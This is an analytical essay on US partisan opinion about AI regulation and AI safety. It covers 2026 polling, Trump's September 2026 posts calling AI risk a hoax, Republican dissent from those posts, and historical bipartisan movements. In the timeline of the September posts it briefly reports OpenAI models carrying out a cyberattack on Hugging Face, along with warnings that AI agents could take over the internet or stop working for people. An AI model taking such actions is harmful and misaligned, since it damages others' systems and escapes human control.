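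That explanation works less well for companies, which had not changed hands, although some of their executives had grown closer to Trump. It also doesn't easily account for Republicans becoming less concerned about AI in daily life. Party cues might explain all of these changes, but Pew's figures alone can't link them to any leader's statements.

The parties switched positions on AI without a mass movement for AI safety, which supports the reply that AI can become partisan whether or not advocates organize. It also means that agreement between the parties in one year doesn't reliably predict agreement in the next, as was true of climate change in 1997.

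### Beliefs that politicians could exploit

A new division may be forming over jobs. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) used Gallup's panel of American workers to compare how Democrats and Republicans use AI and what they expect from it. In the first quarter of 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for education, and it reversed once they also accounted for occupation and industry.

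Through 2025, Democrats and Republicans showed no statistically significant difference in their fear of losing a job to AI. By early 2026 they differed by 4.2 percentage points, and differences in their education and work did not explain the gap. Bloom and Makridis think beliefs about AI may be starting to diverge faster than people's circumstances.

Annenberg found a much larger difference in the same months. 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. The two measures can differ because people sometimes worry about things they consider unlikely, and because Democrats more often work in occupations exposed to AI. A new 4-point gap may also fade, but it is worth watching because politicians already know how to campaign on unemployment.

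The political scientist Sophie Borwein and four co-authors asked about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada what AI would do to jobs, prices and the quality of products. They then used a statistical method called latent class analysis to group people by patterns in their answers (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). For example, one person may expect AI to help workers and make goods cheaper, while another expects companies to replace workers and harm consumers.

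Borwein and her co-authors found four sets of beliefs that predicted what people wanted the government to do. Those who saw AI as a threat preferred policies to delay or stop job losses, which could include heavy regulation or bans. Optimists preferred retraining and other policies to help workers adapt. These beliefs lined up with people's existing political preferences, and the researchers concluded that politicians could easily win support by playing on them.

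The study covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether people took these beliefs from their parties or reached them independently. It also concerns the economy rather than catastrophic risk, but the two subjects may be hard to keep separate. If one party promised to stop AI from replacing workers and the other promised to help workers adapt, voters might see a law that delays powerful models as a victory for the first party, even if its sponsors cared only about safety.

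### Why the agreement may be shallow

Few Americans treated AI as a leading political issue for most of 2026. In a July survey of voters by the news outlet Puck (2026), 2% named it as the country's most important issue and another 2% put it second. Interest then rose quickly in Navigator's polls, which asked people to choose five priorities for the president and Congress. The share who included AI went from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. In October, 61% included inflation and the cost of living.

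Voters who have hardly thought about AI policy may sincerely want "more regulation" without knowing which rules they would support or what they would give up for them. Suppose, for illustration, that only a third of the 61% of Republicans who want more regulation feel strongly about it. If Republican leaders campaigned against it and half of the others changed their minds, Republican support would fall to about 41%. The 61% figure would then have been a poor forecast of Republican support after a political fight, even though it accurately measured what people said beforehand.

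Opinions on the main dispute in Congress look unsettled. Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead in regulating AI, and 33% of respondents, including 37% of Republicans, weren't sure. Only 15% chose the states, but that doesn't mean the public supports preemption, since someone can want federal leadership and still want states to be free to pass stricter laws.

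In *Trump and AI*, 42% of Republicans were also unsure whether they approved of Trump's AI policy, although practically all had an opinion of his performance as president. When the pollsters asked whether Trump put innovation or safety first, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% didn't know. In Zaller's terms, many had not yet received a clear cue. They may support regulation partly because they don't know how much Trump disagrees with it.

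Some survey results suggest that the agreement goes deeper than this. In Annenberg's survey, 78% of adults had heard at least a moderate amount about AI and two-thirds had used it at least a few times in the past month, so most people were not relying entirely on politicians for their impressions. Support for regulation also extended well beyond people who feared the technology. Of those who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% thought the government had done too little, and 62% of frequent users in Navigator's survey wanted more regulation.

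## What happened to opinion when party leaders spoke about AI

On September 14, 2026, Donald Trump called the danger of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Before then, Republican voters could tell pollsters that AI needed more regulation without obviously contradicting him. Polls from the weeks after his statement are the most direct evidence so far on whether Republican voters would follow him. Experiments would be better evidence, but hardly any exist.

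### Experiments on AI

A good experiment would describe one AI rule to everyone, tell a random half that Trump opposed it, and compare the answers within each party. Mitts and Raviv (2024) came fairly close in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*. In a representative survey of Americans, they randomly varied the content and source of media messages about AI, then measured support for regulation. The messages concerned racial bias in decision-making, job automation, and the social effects of large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

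The abstract describes this design but gives no results. Even strong results would need careful interpretation, because none of the three themes is about catastrophic risk, and racial bias already divided state legislators when it came up in AI bills.

There seems to be no published experiment that attaches Trump's name to an AI safety rule, perhaps because party leaders said little about AI until recently. The Institute for Family Studies attached party labels to an AI policy, but it measured how the policy affected a candidate's popularity, whereas cue-taking is the effect of a politician on a policy's popularity. The experiment by Brodeur and colleagues measured policy views, but its messengers were scientists and news outlets.

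### Two years of Trump's support for the industry

Repeated survey questions can show whether opinion changed as Trump embraced AI companies. In the first week of his second term, he signed an order to remove "barriers" to American AI. He published an action plan called "Winning the AI Race" in July 2025 and announced a research program called the Genesis Mission that November. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* concluded soon afterwards that Republicans had become "the AI party", although Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley were still warning about AI.

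The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of America's 100 most visible companies. The Washington Times (2026) reported that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Republicans had also come to rate Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok higher than Democrats did. In the 2026 survey, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats.

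These figures show the parties moving apart, but not how far each one moved. The Washington Times wrote that Republicans had warmed to AI companies while Democrats now had almost no favorable view of them. The claim about Democrats is hard to reconcile with the 35% of Democrats whose opinion of AI had improved.

Anthropic's partisan gap was only 1 point. It sells similar products to OpenAI, so if Republicans had simply come to like AI, both companies should have benefited. The obvious difference is their relationship with Trump. Earlier in 2026, he and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because the company would not allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or in mass surveillance of Americans. The contrast fits the idea that voters judge an AI company partly by whether their party's leader likes it.

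However, John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, went too far in calling Anthropic the exception to a shift to the right. Anthropic first appeared in the poll in 2026, so it has no earlier score to compare. OpenAI also changed in ways that had nothing to do with Trump, such as moving from a nonprofit toward a for-profit structure, which may have bothered Democrats more than Republicans. And a company's reputation is a poor measure of people's views on regulating it.

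Opinion researchers can compare the parties' movements with a calculation called difference-in-differences:

change among Republicans − change among Democrats

A negative result means the measured opinion rose less, or fell more, among Republicans than among Democrats. The table applies the formula to two of Pew's repeated questions and to figures from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The YouGov figures divide people by ideology instead of party.

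| Opinion | Period | Republicans | Democrats | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 2023–25 | 59% to 50% | 46% to 51% | −9 − 5 = −14 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly (Pew) | 2024–26 | 60% to 53% | 59% to 65% | −7 − 6 = −13 |
| Worried about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 2023–26 | 45% to 44% (conservatives) | 42% to 61% (liberals) | −1 − 19 = −20 |

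Opinion shifted in both parties on Pew's questions. On extinction, conservatives' views hardly changed, and liberals accounted for almost all of the divergence. That looks more like Democrats reacting against Trump and the executives around him than Republicans following him. Many Republicans seem to have reacted against Democratic leaders in a similar way on climate change.

Trump may still have influenced conservatives even though their answers held steady. AI became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, and without his enthusiasm conservatives might have grown more worried, as liberals did. A participant in the forum debate *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* also pointed out that when YouGov asks people how "concerned" they are about extinction, they may or may not take into account how likely they think it is. Some of the liberals' 19-point rise could therefore come from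 a change in how they read the question.

### The September 2026 posts

The episode took only a few days, though its background went back to the summer:

- **July:** OpenAI's models carry out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company.
- **September 12:** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publishes a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development. He worries that a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI supports him that weekend.
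- **September 13:** Trump, speaking in Ireland, calls people who want to slow AI down a negative force.
- **September 14:** Trump calls the danger a "HOAX" in a series of social media posts and attacks Amodei and Anthropic.
- **September 15:** Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson have backed Trump, and Democrats have called on Congress to act.

ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) describes the essay and the posts, and Stan's *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026) covers the remarks in Ireland and the parties' responses.

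Besides disagreeing with the warnings, Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and grouped it with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments, Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster*. A Republican who knew nothing about AI could now see it as another dispute in which their side was supposed to defend Trump. His adviser David Sacks had already described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Trump made his accusation before any mass movement for AI safety existed, and the people he singled out were executives.

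Trump offered an argument as well as a party cue. He asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and meant this as a reason for suspicion. But a warning is usually more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests, so some listeners could have taken it as a reason to believe the industry's leaders.

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news network MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said the danger was "not a hoax". Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana worried that AI systems could become something like an independent species that no longer worked for people. Representatives Ralph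 Norman and Jeff Van Drew, who usually side with Trump, also disagreed with him. Hawley and Representative Nick Langworthy argued that Congress had a legitimate role in regulating AI.

A dozen or so Republicans is a lot to disagree publicly with a president whom their party rarely contradicts, but it is around 5% of the about 270 Republicans who were in Congress. Taking a risk seriously is also a much smaller commitment than voting for a law. The House left Washington that week until after the midterms.

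Johnson defended the president by making a narrower claim than the original posts had made. He said Trump had only meant that people would not all be dead in ten years. A Republican could accept that and still want companies to test their models.

Some Republicans in Congress rejected company insiders' warnings about AI because they distrusted the companies. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) described members who saw the apocalyptic talk as an attempt to make money, even though they seemed comfortable with the technology. Their reaction is a counterexample to advocates' common assumption that suspicion of AI companies will lead people to support AI safety.

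### Republican opinion after the posts

*Trump and AI* surveyed likely voters on September 15 and 16, while the posts were still in the news. The poll found that 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy, while 18% disapproved and the rest weren't sure. Many Republicans who approved of Trump therefore did not yet support his AI policy.

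A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on October 5, three weeks after the posts, found that most voters wanted new regulations and thought the government was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, as quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). Stricter regulation was supported by 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). A third of Republicans thought the Trump administration was not taking the risks seriously enough.

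If 61% of Republicans wanted stricter rules and about 67% did not criticize the administration, at least about 28% (61 + 67 − 100) must have been in both groups. They may not have known how strongly Trump opposed regulation, or may have assumed he would accept sensible rules. These Republicans would be the most likely to change their views if Trump gave a clearer cue.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 86% of adults wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. It gives only national totals, but these imply a minimum level of Republican support. If Republicans made up 30% of the sample, and all of the 14% who did not support the standards were Republicans, then 16 of every 30 Republicans, or 53%, would still have supported them. Actual Republican support was almost certainly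 higher, because some of the 14% must have been Democrats and independents.

In the same poll, 30% of adults wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. So most Republicans still supported AI rules in the weeks after Trump's attack, though their support might have been higher without it.

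### Before and after

The best test would compare each party's answers to the same question, from the same pollster, shortly before and after September 14. There seems to be no published pair of polls like this, and the substitutes can be misleading.

A July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84.2% of Republicans and 85.2% of Democrats saw at least some risk to society from AI. Between September 18 and 21, YouGov found that 29% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats thought AI's risks were very serious. These results don't show that Trump widened the partisan gap from 1 point to 24, because the surveys measured different things. Only the July figures include people who saw AI as just somewhat risky, so the parties could have differed just as much in July over how serious the risks were.

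Small changes in the wording of a poll question can have large effects on the results, even when the subject stays the same. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer if there is one, as 37% did in a recent Pew survey. If a pollster offered a middle answer in August and removed it in October, opinion could appear to shift even if nobody had changed their mind.

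Republicans led by 2 points on which party would handle AI better in the New York Times/Siena poll that Rothschild reported on September 15. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) described independents as siding with Democrats on AI. Trump's posts may have shifted opinion toward Democrats, but the difference may also be due to the change of pollster.

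Quinnipiac did repeat one question. In September, 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. But a stable total can hide opposite shifts within the parties. If Republicans and Democrats each made up 30% of adults, a 10-point fall in one party and a 10-point rise in the other would cancel out.

### How to read a difference-in-differences

Suppose a pollster had asked the same question before and after the posts and found these invented results:

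| Worried about advanced AI | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 45% | 47% | +2 |
| Democrats | 50% | 60% | +10 |

Worry about AI rose by 2 points among Republicans and 10 points among Democrats, a difference-in-differences of −8. This suggests that something held Republicans' worry down, although the Republican change alone would suggest that Trump failed to reduce it. The calculation uses the change among Democrats to estimate how Republicans would have changed without Trump's posts, which accounts for news that affects both parties equally, such as Amodei's essay.

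Democrats heard Trump too, so the difference-in-differences includes his effect on them. Suppose the warnings alone would have raised worry by 5 points in each party, but Trump reduced the rise among Republicans by 3 points, and dislike of him raised worry among Democrats by another 5. The difference-in-differences would be −8 even though he had changed his own party's opinion by only 3 points. This matters to advocates because losing Republican support makes a law harder to pass, while extra Democratic support widens the partisan gap without losing any Republican votes.

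The calculation is also valid only if the two parties' views were moving in parallel beforehand, and their views on AI were not. Liberals' fear of extinction had already risen by 19 points since 2023, while conservatives' had stayed flat. If that pattern continued after September 14, the calculation would wrongly count it as an effect of Trump's posts.

Worry was also rising among the general public. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, almost returning to its 2023 level. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. Researchers would need several polls from before the posts to separate the posts' effect from these trends.

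Sampling error is a larger problem for this calculation than for a single percentage, because the error comes from four groups of people. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) gives margins of 6.0 points for Republicans and 5.4 for Democrats. AP-NORC's September poll was larger, with margins of 4.7 and 4.3. If both polls had asked the same AI question, the margin on the difference-in-differences would have been roughly:

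√(6.0² + 5.4² + 4.7² + 4.3²) ≈ 10 points

In two ordinary national polls, an effect of 3 points, or even 8, would be impossible to distinguish from chance. Only a very large reaction to Trump would show up clearly.

The comparison is harder still because a poll in October measured the combined effect of Trump's posts, the Republican dissent, the executives' warnings and weeks of campaign advertisements about data centers. Trump's own position had also become less clear by then. About two weeks after saying that AI needed no guardrails except a strong president, he announced that several large developers had voluntarily agreed to follow safety principles, including independent audits, as 商傳媒 reported. Although the agreements set no penalty for breaking them, a Republican who heard about them could reasonably think that Trump now favored some safeguards.

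A change in the country's general mood is a less likely explanation, at least for a sudden shift. In both of AP-NORC's polls, in July and September, 26% of adults thought the country was heading in the right direction.

### People who stop calling themselves Republican

As with climate change, a party's average opinion on AI can shift because people leave the party. Suppose 50 of 100 Republicans are worried about AI. Ten of the worried ones become disillusioned with Trump and start calling themselves independents. Now 40 of the remaining 90 Republicans are worried, or 44%. A poll would show a 6-point fall in worry among Republicans, although nobody's opinion of AI had changed.

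Pollsters can limit the problem by weighting, which means counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample resembles the population. Quinnipiac University (2026) weights its results to recent benchmarks for party identification and to the 2024 presidential vote. This stops the share of Republicans from jumping between polls, but it can't ensure that people who still call themselves Republicans have the same opinions as those who did before.

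One remedy is to group people by how they voted in 2024, which they can't change, although some may misremember it. A better one is to interview the same people again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults between June 16 and July 19, 1,241 of whom had also taken part in its previous survey. If it asked them the same AI questions again after September, researchers could group them by their party in July and see whether the same Republicans had changed their minds.

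### Why the cue may have been weak

Several conditions made it easier for Trump to shift opinion. AI risk is new and technical, his posts received heavy coverage, and in experiments Republicans had adopted both liberal and conservative positions from him. Many people also seemed to hold their views loosely. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction, or 25% of all voters, did not name AI as a top-two issue.

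However, Republicans heard conflicting cues from their own party, which earlier experiments suggest should weaken a leader's influence. They also heard warnings from the heads of AI companies. Such warnings may do little on their own, since *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that earlier ones from prominent experts had increased public interest in AI regulation. But in September 2026 dissenting Republicans could cite the companies, as Tillis did when he said that anyone telling Trump it was a hoax should look at what Anthropic had seen.

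Trump's message also didn't match the question pollsters were asking. He denied that AI would destroy humanity, but a Republican who agreed with him could still support regulation to protect jobs or children. A presidential attack on a specific bill would be a much better test of whether Republican voters would abandon a safety rule.

The Reuters/Ipsos and Navigator polls in October both found that 61% of Republicans supported more or stricter regulation, so a collapse in support in the first few weeks looks unlikely. Slower damage is still quite possible, because the parties had moved apart by double digits on several questions over the previous two or three years, and no single speech or post seems to have caused this.

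The polls also don't separate Republicans who had heard about the posts from those who hadn't. On Zaller's model, the effect should appear first among Republicans who follow politics closely. These Republicans are also more likely to vote in primaries, so Republican politicians could face pressure to agree with Trump before national polls showed much change.

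## Mass movements that won support from both parties

In 1905 Ohio's Republican governor, Myron Herrick, lost re-election while his party's other statewide candidates won. He had weakened a bill that would have let city neighborhoods vote to close their saloons. The Anti-Saloon League, many of whose followers normally voted Republican, had campaigned for his Democratic opponent.

Neither party could take the League's followers for granted. If AI safety advocates could build a similar mass following, it wouldn't have to tie their cause to the Democrats. Five American movements give some idea of whether that is realistic.

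People often call a cause bipartisan because one senator from the other party has spoken up for it. A stricter test has three parts:

- Large numbers of both parties' voters support the cause.
- Politicians from both parties sponsor its main measure, and most of the members of each party who vote on it vote in favor.
- The cooperation lasts at least ten years, which is long enough to outlive a president.

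The ten-year line is arbitrary, and a cause that fails the test can still get a law passed. In a Senate split 50–50, an AI bill backed by all 50 Democrats and 10 Republicans would reach 60 votes, even though four-fifths of Republicans opposed it.

### The Anti-Saloon League

The Anti-Saloon League began in Oberlin, Ohio, in 1893 and soon had branches across the country. Ohio State University's *Anti-Saloon League* describes it as a nonpartisan organization that worked through churches and dealt only with prohibition. It supported whichever candidate would vote "dry", regardless of his party or whether he drank.

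This works best in close elections. Suppose 46% of a district's voters always vote Republican, 44% always vote Democratic, and 10% vote for whoever will close the saloons. The 10% decide the result, so both candidates have reason to court them, even though the other 90% care more about something else.

The League started with a modest demand called local option, which let voters in a town or county decide whether to allow saloons. By 1912, according to the Newberry Library, it had taken that strategy as far as it could. The next year it began campaigning for a constitutional amendment. The House approved one in December 1917 by 282 to 128, with 69% of voting members in each party in favor (Democrats 141–64, Republicans 137–62).

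The League's discipline was only one reason for its success. Taxes on its opponents, the brewers and distillers, had supplied about a third of federal revenue before the income tax was introduced in 1913. These opponents didn't stay united, because many brewers hoped Congress would ban spirits but not beer. The war with Germany then made brewers with German names easy to attack.

In 1928 the Democrats nominated Al Smith, an open opponent of Prohibition. Citizendium's *Anti-Saloon League* notes that the League was less effective against him because its audience was already Republican. Those voters couldn't threaten to desert Smith because they would never have supported him. Smith lost, but the Democrats called for repeal in their 1932 platform, and Prohibition ended the following year. Many Americans had also grown tired of a law they were breaking, although one senator said they voted in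 favor of it.

An AI safety group could copy the League's method, but it doesn't yet have enough voters. In July 2026, 2% of voters named AI as the country's most important issue. If all of them switched from one candidate to the other, they could overturn a lead of just under four points, but many are probably firm partisans who wouldn't switch. Primaries suit the method better because turnout is low and nobody has to vote for the other party. The League did much of its work in the South through Democratic primaries, which decided most elections there. The AI industry's main political network already supports friendly candidates in both parties, with money instead of votes.

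### Mothers Against Drunk Driving

Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) in 1980, after a repeat drunk driver killed her 13-year-old daughter. One of the group's main demands became a national drinking age of 21. According to Boston University, 29 states lowered their drinking ages to 18 between 1970 and 1975, and many then had more alcohol-related crashes. Some states raised the age again and others didn't, so teenagers drove across state lines to drink.

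Frank Lautenberg, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, proposed withholding some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. Ronald Reagan shared the goal but thought each state should decide. He changed his mind after the House passed a similar bill. According to Christianity Today's *Reagan Supports Raising Drinking Age Nationwide to 21*, his transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, announced the switch at a rally for the measure, when 23 states already had a drinking age of 21.

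The Senate adopted Lautenberg's amendment by 81 to 16 in June 1984, according to *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 529* in Voteview's database of congressional votes. Republicans held 55 seats and Democrats 45, so the 81 votes must have included at least 36 Republicans and at least 26 Democrats, a majority of each party.

MADD had some advantages that few movements share. Its leading members were bereaved parents, and nobody campaigns in favor of drunk driving. A higher drinking age mainly affected people aged 18 to 20, who seldom vote, and bars and shops, which would lose some customers but stay in business. Several states had also already raised their drinking age. At the signing ceremony, Reagan said that teenage driving deaths had fallen by 26% in New Jersey, 23% in Illinois and 31% in Michigan after those states did so (Reagan Library, 1984). Such before-and-after figures can exaggerate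 a law's effect because other things change at the same time, but they gave legislators stronger evidence than a forecast would have.

Broward College's *Legal Drinking Age* reports that every state had adopted a drinking age of 21 by 1988. Roll Call's *21 at 21* (2005) describes Lautenberg and Dole, by then a Republican senator, celebrating the law's 21st anniversary with MADD.

### The disability rights movement

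The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 placed much greater demands on businesses. It banned discrimination in jobs, transport and places open to the public, and it required employers to make reasonable changes for disabled workers. A loose alliance of many organizations campaigned for it. Some negotiated with senators, while others sent activists to leave their wheelchairs and crawl up the steps of the Capitol.

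Politicians noticed that disabled people and their relatives belong to both parties. George H. W. Bush promised disabled people civil rights legislation during his 1988 presidential campaign. Corada's *Creating a Workable ADA*, a chapter from a history of the law, cites a poll suggesting that his wide lead among disabled voters was a deciding factor in his victory. That is doubtful, since he won by nearly 8 points nationally, but a campaign has reason to court any group of voters it believes might matter. Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, had lost the use of his right arm in the Second World War. In his 1990 *Statement on Final Passage of the Americans with Disabilities Act*, he called the bill just and fair.

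A Democrat and a Republican sponsored the Americans with Disabilities Act in each chamber: Tom Harkin and David Durenberger in the Senate, and Tony Coelho and Hamilton Fish in the House, according to ADA National Network's *ADA Revised, Introduced*. Harkin and Edward Kennedy then spent the summer of 1989 negotiating with the Bush administration. They settled so much in advance that the committee meeting to amend the bill took less than an hour, according to Corada's *Senate Approval*.

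The main opposition came from small businesses. The head of their largest lobby told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that the bill would be "a nightmare for small companies" and complained that Congress hadn't listed the disabilities it covered. The final House vote in July 1990 was still 377–28, with Democrats voting 232–5 and Republicans 145–23, according to the Clerk of the House's *Roll Call 228* (1990).

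The parties had disagreed far more over the details. One amendment would have treated an accommodation as too burdensome if it cost more than 10% of the worker's salary. It failed by 187 to 213, and Corada's *Moving to the House Floor* reports that 74% of Republicans voted for it and 71% of Democrats against. Yet 86% of the Republicans who voted on the final bill supported it. If the same members took part in both votes, at least 60% of Republicans (74 + 86 − 100) voted for the limit and then for the bill without it.

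The sponsor of Idaho's court software bill won agreement by dropping its strongest requirement. The agreement on the ADA is more encouraging because the bill's supporters kept theirs. By then a Republican president wanted to sign the bill, and a vote against it would have looked like a vote against disabled people.

Another dispute split both parties. A Texas Democrat wanted to let employers move workers with contagious diseases, chiefly AIDS, out of food-handling jobs. Corada's *Conference Proceedings and Final Passage* shows that in the Senate, more than a third of Democrats sided with most Republicans on the proposal. Negotiators later replaced it with a weaker provision.

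George H. W. Bush expected the Americans with Disabilities Act to win him votes, but VCU Libraries' *George Bush and the Americans with Disabilities Act* concludes that neither he nor his party gained those votes. That didn't turn Republicans against the law, and in 2008 his son, President George W. Bush, signed a bill that restored protections the Supreme Court had narrowed.

### The environmental movement after Earth Day

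On April 22, 1970, about 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day, one of the largest mass mobilizations in the country's history. Gaylord Nelson, a Democratic senator, had proposed it and recruited a Republican congressman, Pete McCloskey, to lead it with him, and at first it brought the parties together.

That year the Clean Air Act passed the House 374–1 and the Senate 73–0. Three years later the Endangered Species Act passed 355–4 and 92–0. Richard Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency, partly because he expected to face Edmund Muskie, the Senate's leading environmentalist, in the 1972 election. Nixon vetoed a clean water bill in 1972 because of its cost, and Congress overrode him 247–23 and 52–12.

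The environmental movement had far too many aims to count as a single-issue campaign, but like the Anti-Saloon League, it targeted politicians regardless of party. Environmental Action, the group that had organized Earth Day, named a "Dirty Dozen" of congressmen from both parties with poor records on the environment, and seven of the 12 lost in 1970. Some of them might have lost anyway. But George Fallon, a Baltimore Democrat who chaired the committee on public works, lost to a challenger from his own party, so Democrats could see that the movement was a threat to them too.

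People could see the harm when rivers caught fire and smog hid city skylines, and the first laws put most of the visible cost on car makers and factories. Later rules also restricted ranchers, loggers and landowners, many of them Republicans in western states. Reagan campaigned for president in 1980 against excessive regulation, and his first interior secretary, James Watt, treated environmental groups as enemies.

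Even so, the agreement took a long time to break down. In 1990, Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act by votes of 401–25 in the House and 89–10 in the Senate, and a Republican president had proposed the changes. Congress divided sharply over the environment after 1994, most prominently over climate change. By then the movement had kept support from both parties for more than 20 years, so mass protest can't have been enough by itself to make the environment partisan.

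### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how carefully her campaign avoided looking radical. The campaign planned to win over peace groups, then large national organizations, then the general public, and to enter electoral politics last. It turned down offices on the East Coast and put its headquarters in St. Louis.

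The freeze drew early support from both parties. In November 1980, voters in western Massachusetts approved a freeze in 30 of the 33 communities that Reagan carried on the same day, according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*. In March 1982, Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, announced a freeze resolution. That June, nearly a million people rallied in New York, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the resolution 26 to 9 with the support of seven Republicans, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*. That autumn, the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it.

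Reagan fought hard against the freeze campaign. He said a freeze would leave the country open to "nuclear blackmail", and he told reporters that "foreign agents" had helped start the campaign. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it. Trump's claim in 2026 that Democrats were behind a panic about AI had the same purpose as Reagan's claim about foreign agents, which was to give supporters a reason to distrust the people issuing the warnings.

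Some of Reagan's advisers preferred a subtler approach. Maar found a memo in which James Cicconi, a White House aide, argued that the administration had to adopt the word "freeze" to win over any significant part of the movement. Reagan endorsed a rival resolution, sponsored by the Democrat Henry Jackson and the Republican John Warner. It called for a freeze only after both countries had cut their weapons to equal levels, so new American missiles could go ahead in the meantime. Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* reported 61 sponsors in the Senate and 103 in the House. Senators from both parties could therefore tell voters that they supported a freeze while opposing the one the movement wanted.

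In August 1982 the House voted 204 to 202 to replace the freeze movement's resolution with a substitute backed by Reagan, according to Voteview. Democrats gained 26 seats that November, and the next May the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. Democrats voted 218–43 in favor and Republicans 106–60 against, so the resolution had real Republican support, though only from 36% of those who voted. The Senate, which Republicans controlled, set aside Kennedy's version in October by 58 to 40.

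The House had also softened the text, leaving American and Soviet negotiators to decide "when and how" to freeze. Illinois Issues (1983) judged that the result neither endorsed Reagan's policy nor totally repudiated it. Within weeks Congress approved money for a new missile, the MX. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but their nominee, Walter Mondale, didn't make it a defining issue, and Reagan won 49 states. Maar thinks the campaign suffered from tying itself to a party that was lukewarm about the idea. The campaign had also lost momentum in March 1983, when Reagan proposed a missile shield that he said could make nuclear weapons obsolete.

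Public opinion was steadier than Congress. Six polls in 1982 and five in 1983 found almost the same result, with the 1983 polls averaging 72% in favor of a freeze and 20% against. Evangelical Christians, whom Reagan had courted heavily, supported a freeze by more than 3 to 1 in a Gallup poll. So Reagan's attacks didn't lower overall support, though opposite shifts within the parties could have cancelled out in the national totals. He kept the support of Republican politicians, and many people who favored a freeze voted for him anyway.

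The freeze fits a broader pattern. *Nuclear Weapons, Protest, and American Political Parties, 1944-2020* (Heaney, 2024) compares party platforms with newspaper coverage of protests and finds that Democrats seemed to respond to antinuclear protest, while protesters seemed to respond to Republicans. If so, a movement can drift toward the Democrats without planning to, because it grows when Republicans alarm its members and Democrats then respond to it. The evidence is thin, because it covers only 20 presidential elections, relies on one newspaper, and comes from a draft in which Heaney alone classified the platforms.

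The freeze campaign failed the test but was still useful. In April 1982, a few weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield backed the freeze, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In 1987 he signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles, which the Senate approved 93–5. Wittner gives the movement much of the credit for both, while other historians emphasize Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons. The timing supports Wittner on the change of language, but gives weaker support to his view of the treaty, because the treaty came after the campaign had faded and Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in the Soviet Union.

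### What the bipartisan movements had in common

The table compares the movements on six features that might explain these outcomes, and scores AI safety on the same ones.

| Feature | Anti-Saloon League | Drinking age | Disability rights | Environment | Nuclear freeze | AI safety in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single demand | Yes | Yes | Yes, one bill | No | Yes | No |
| Identifiable victims | Drinkers' families | Crash victims | Disabled people | People living with pollution | None yet | Few, mostly of other AI harms |
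| Members in both parties | Yes, until the 1920s | Yes | Yes | Yes, at first | Yes among voters, less among politicians | Yes among voters, less among donors |
| Concentrated industry opponent | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes, but divided |
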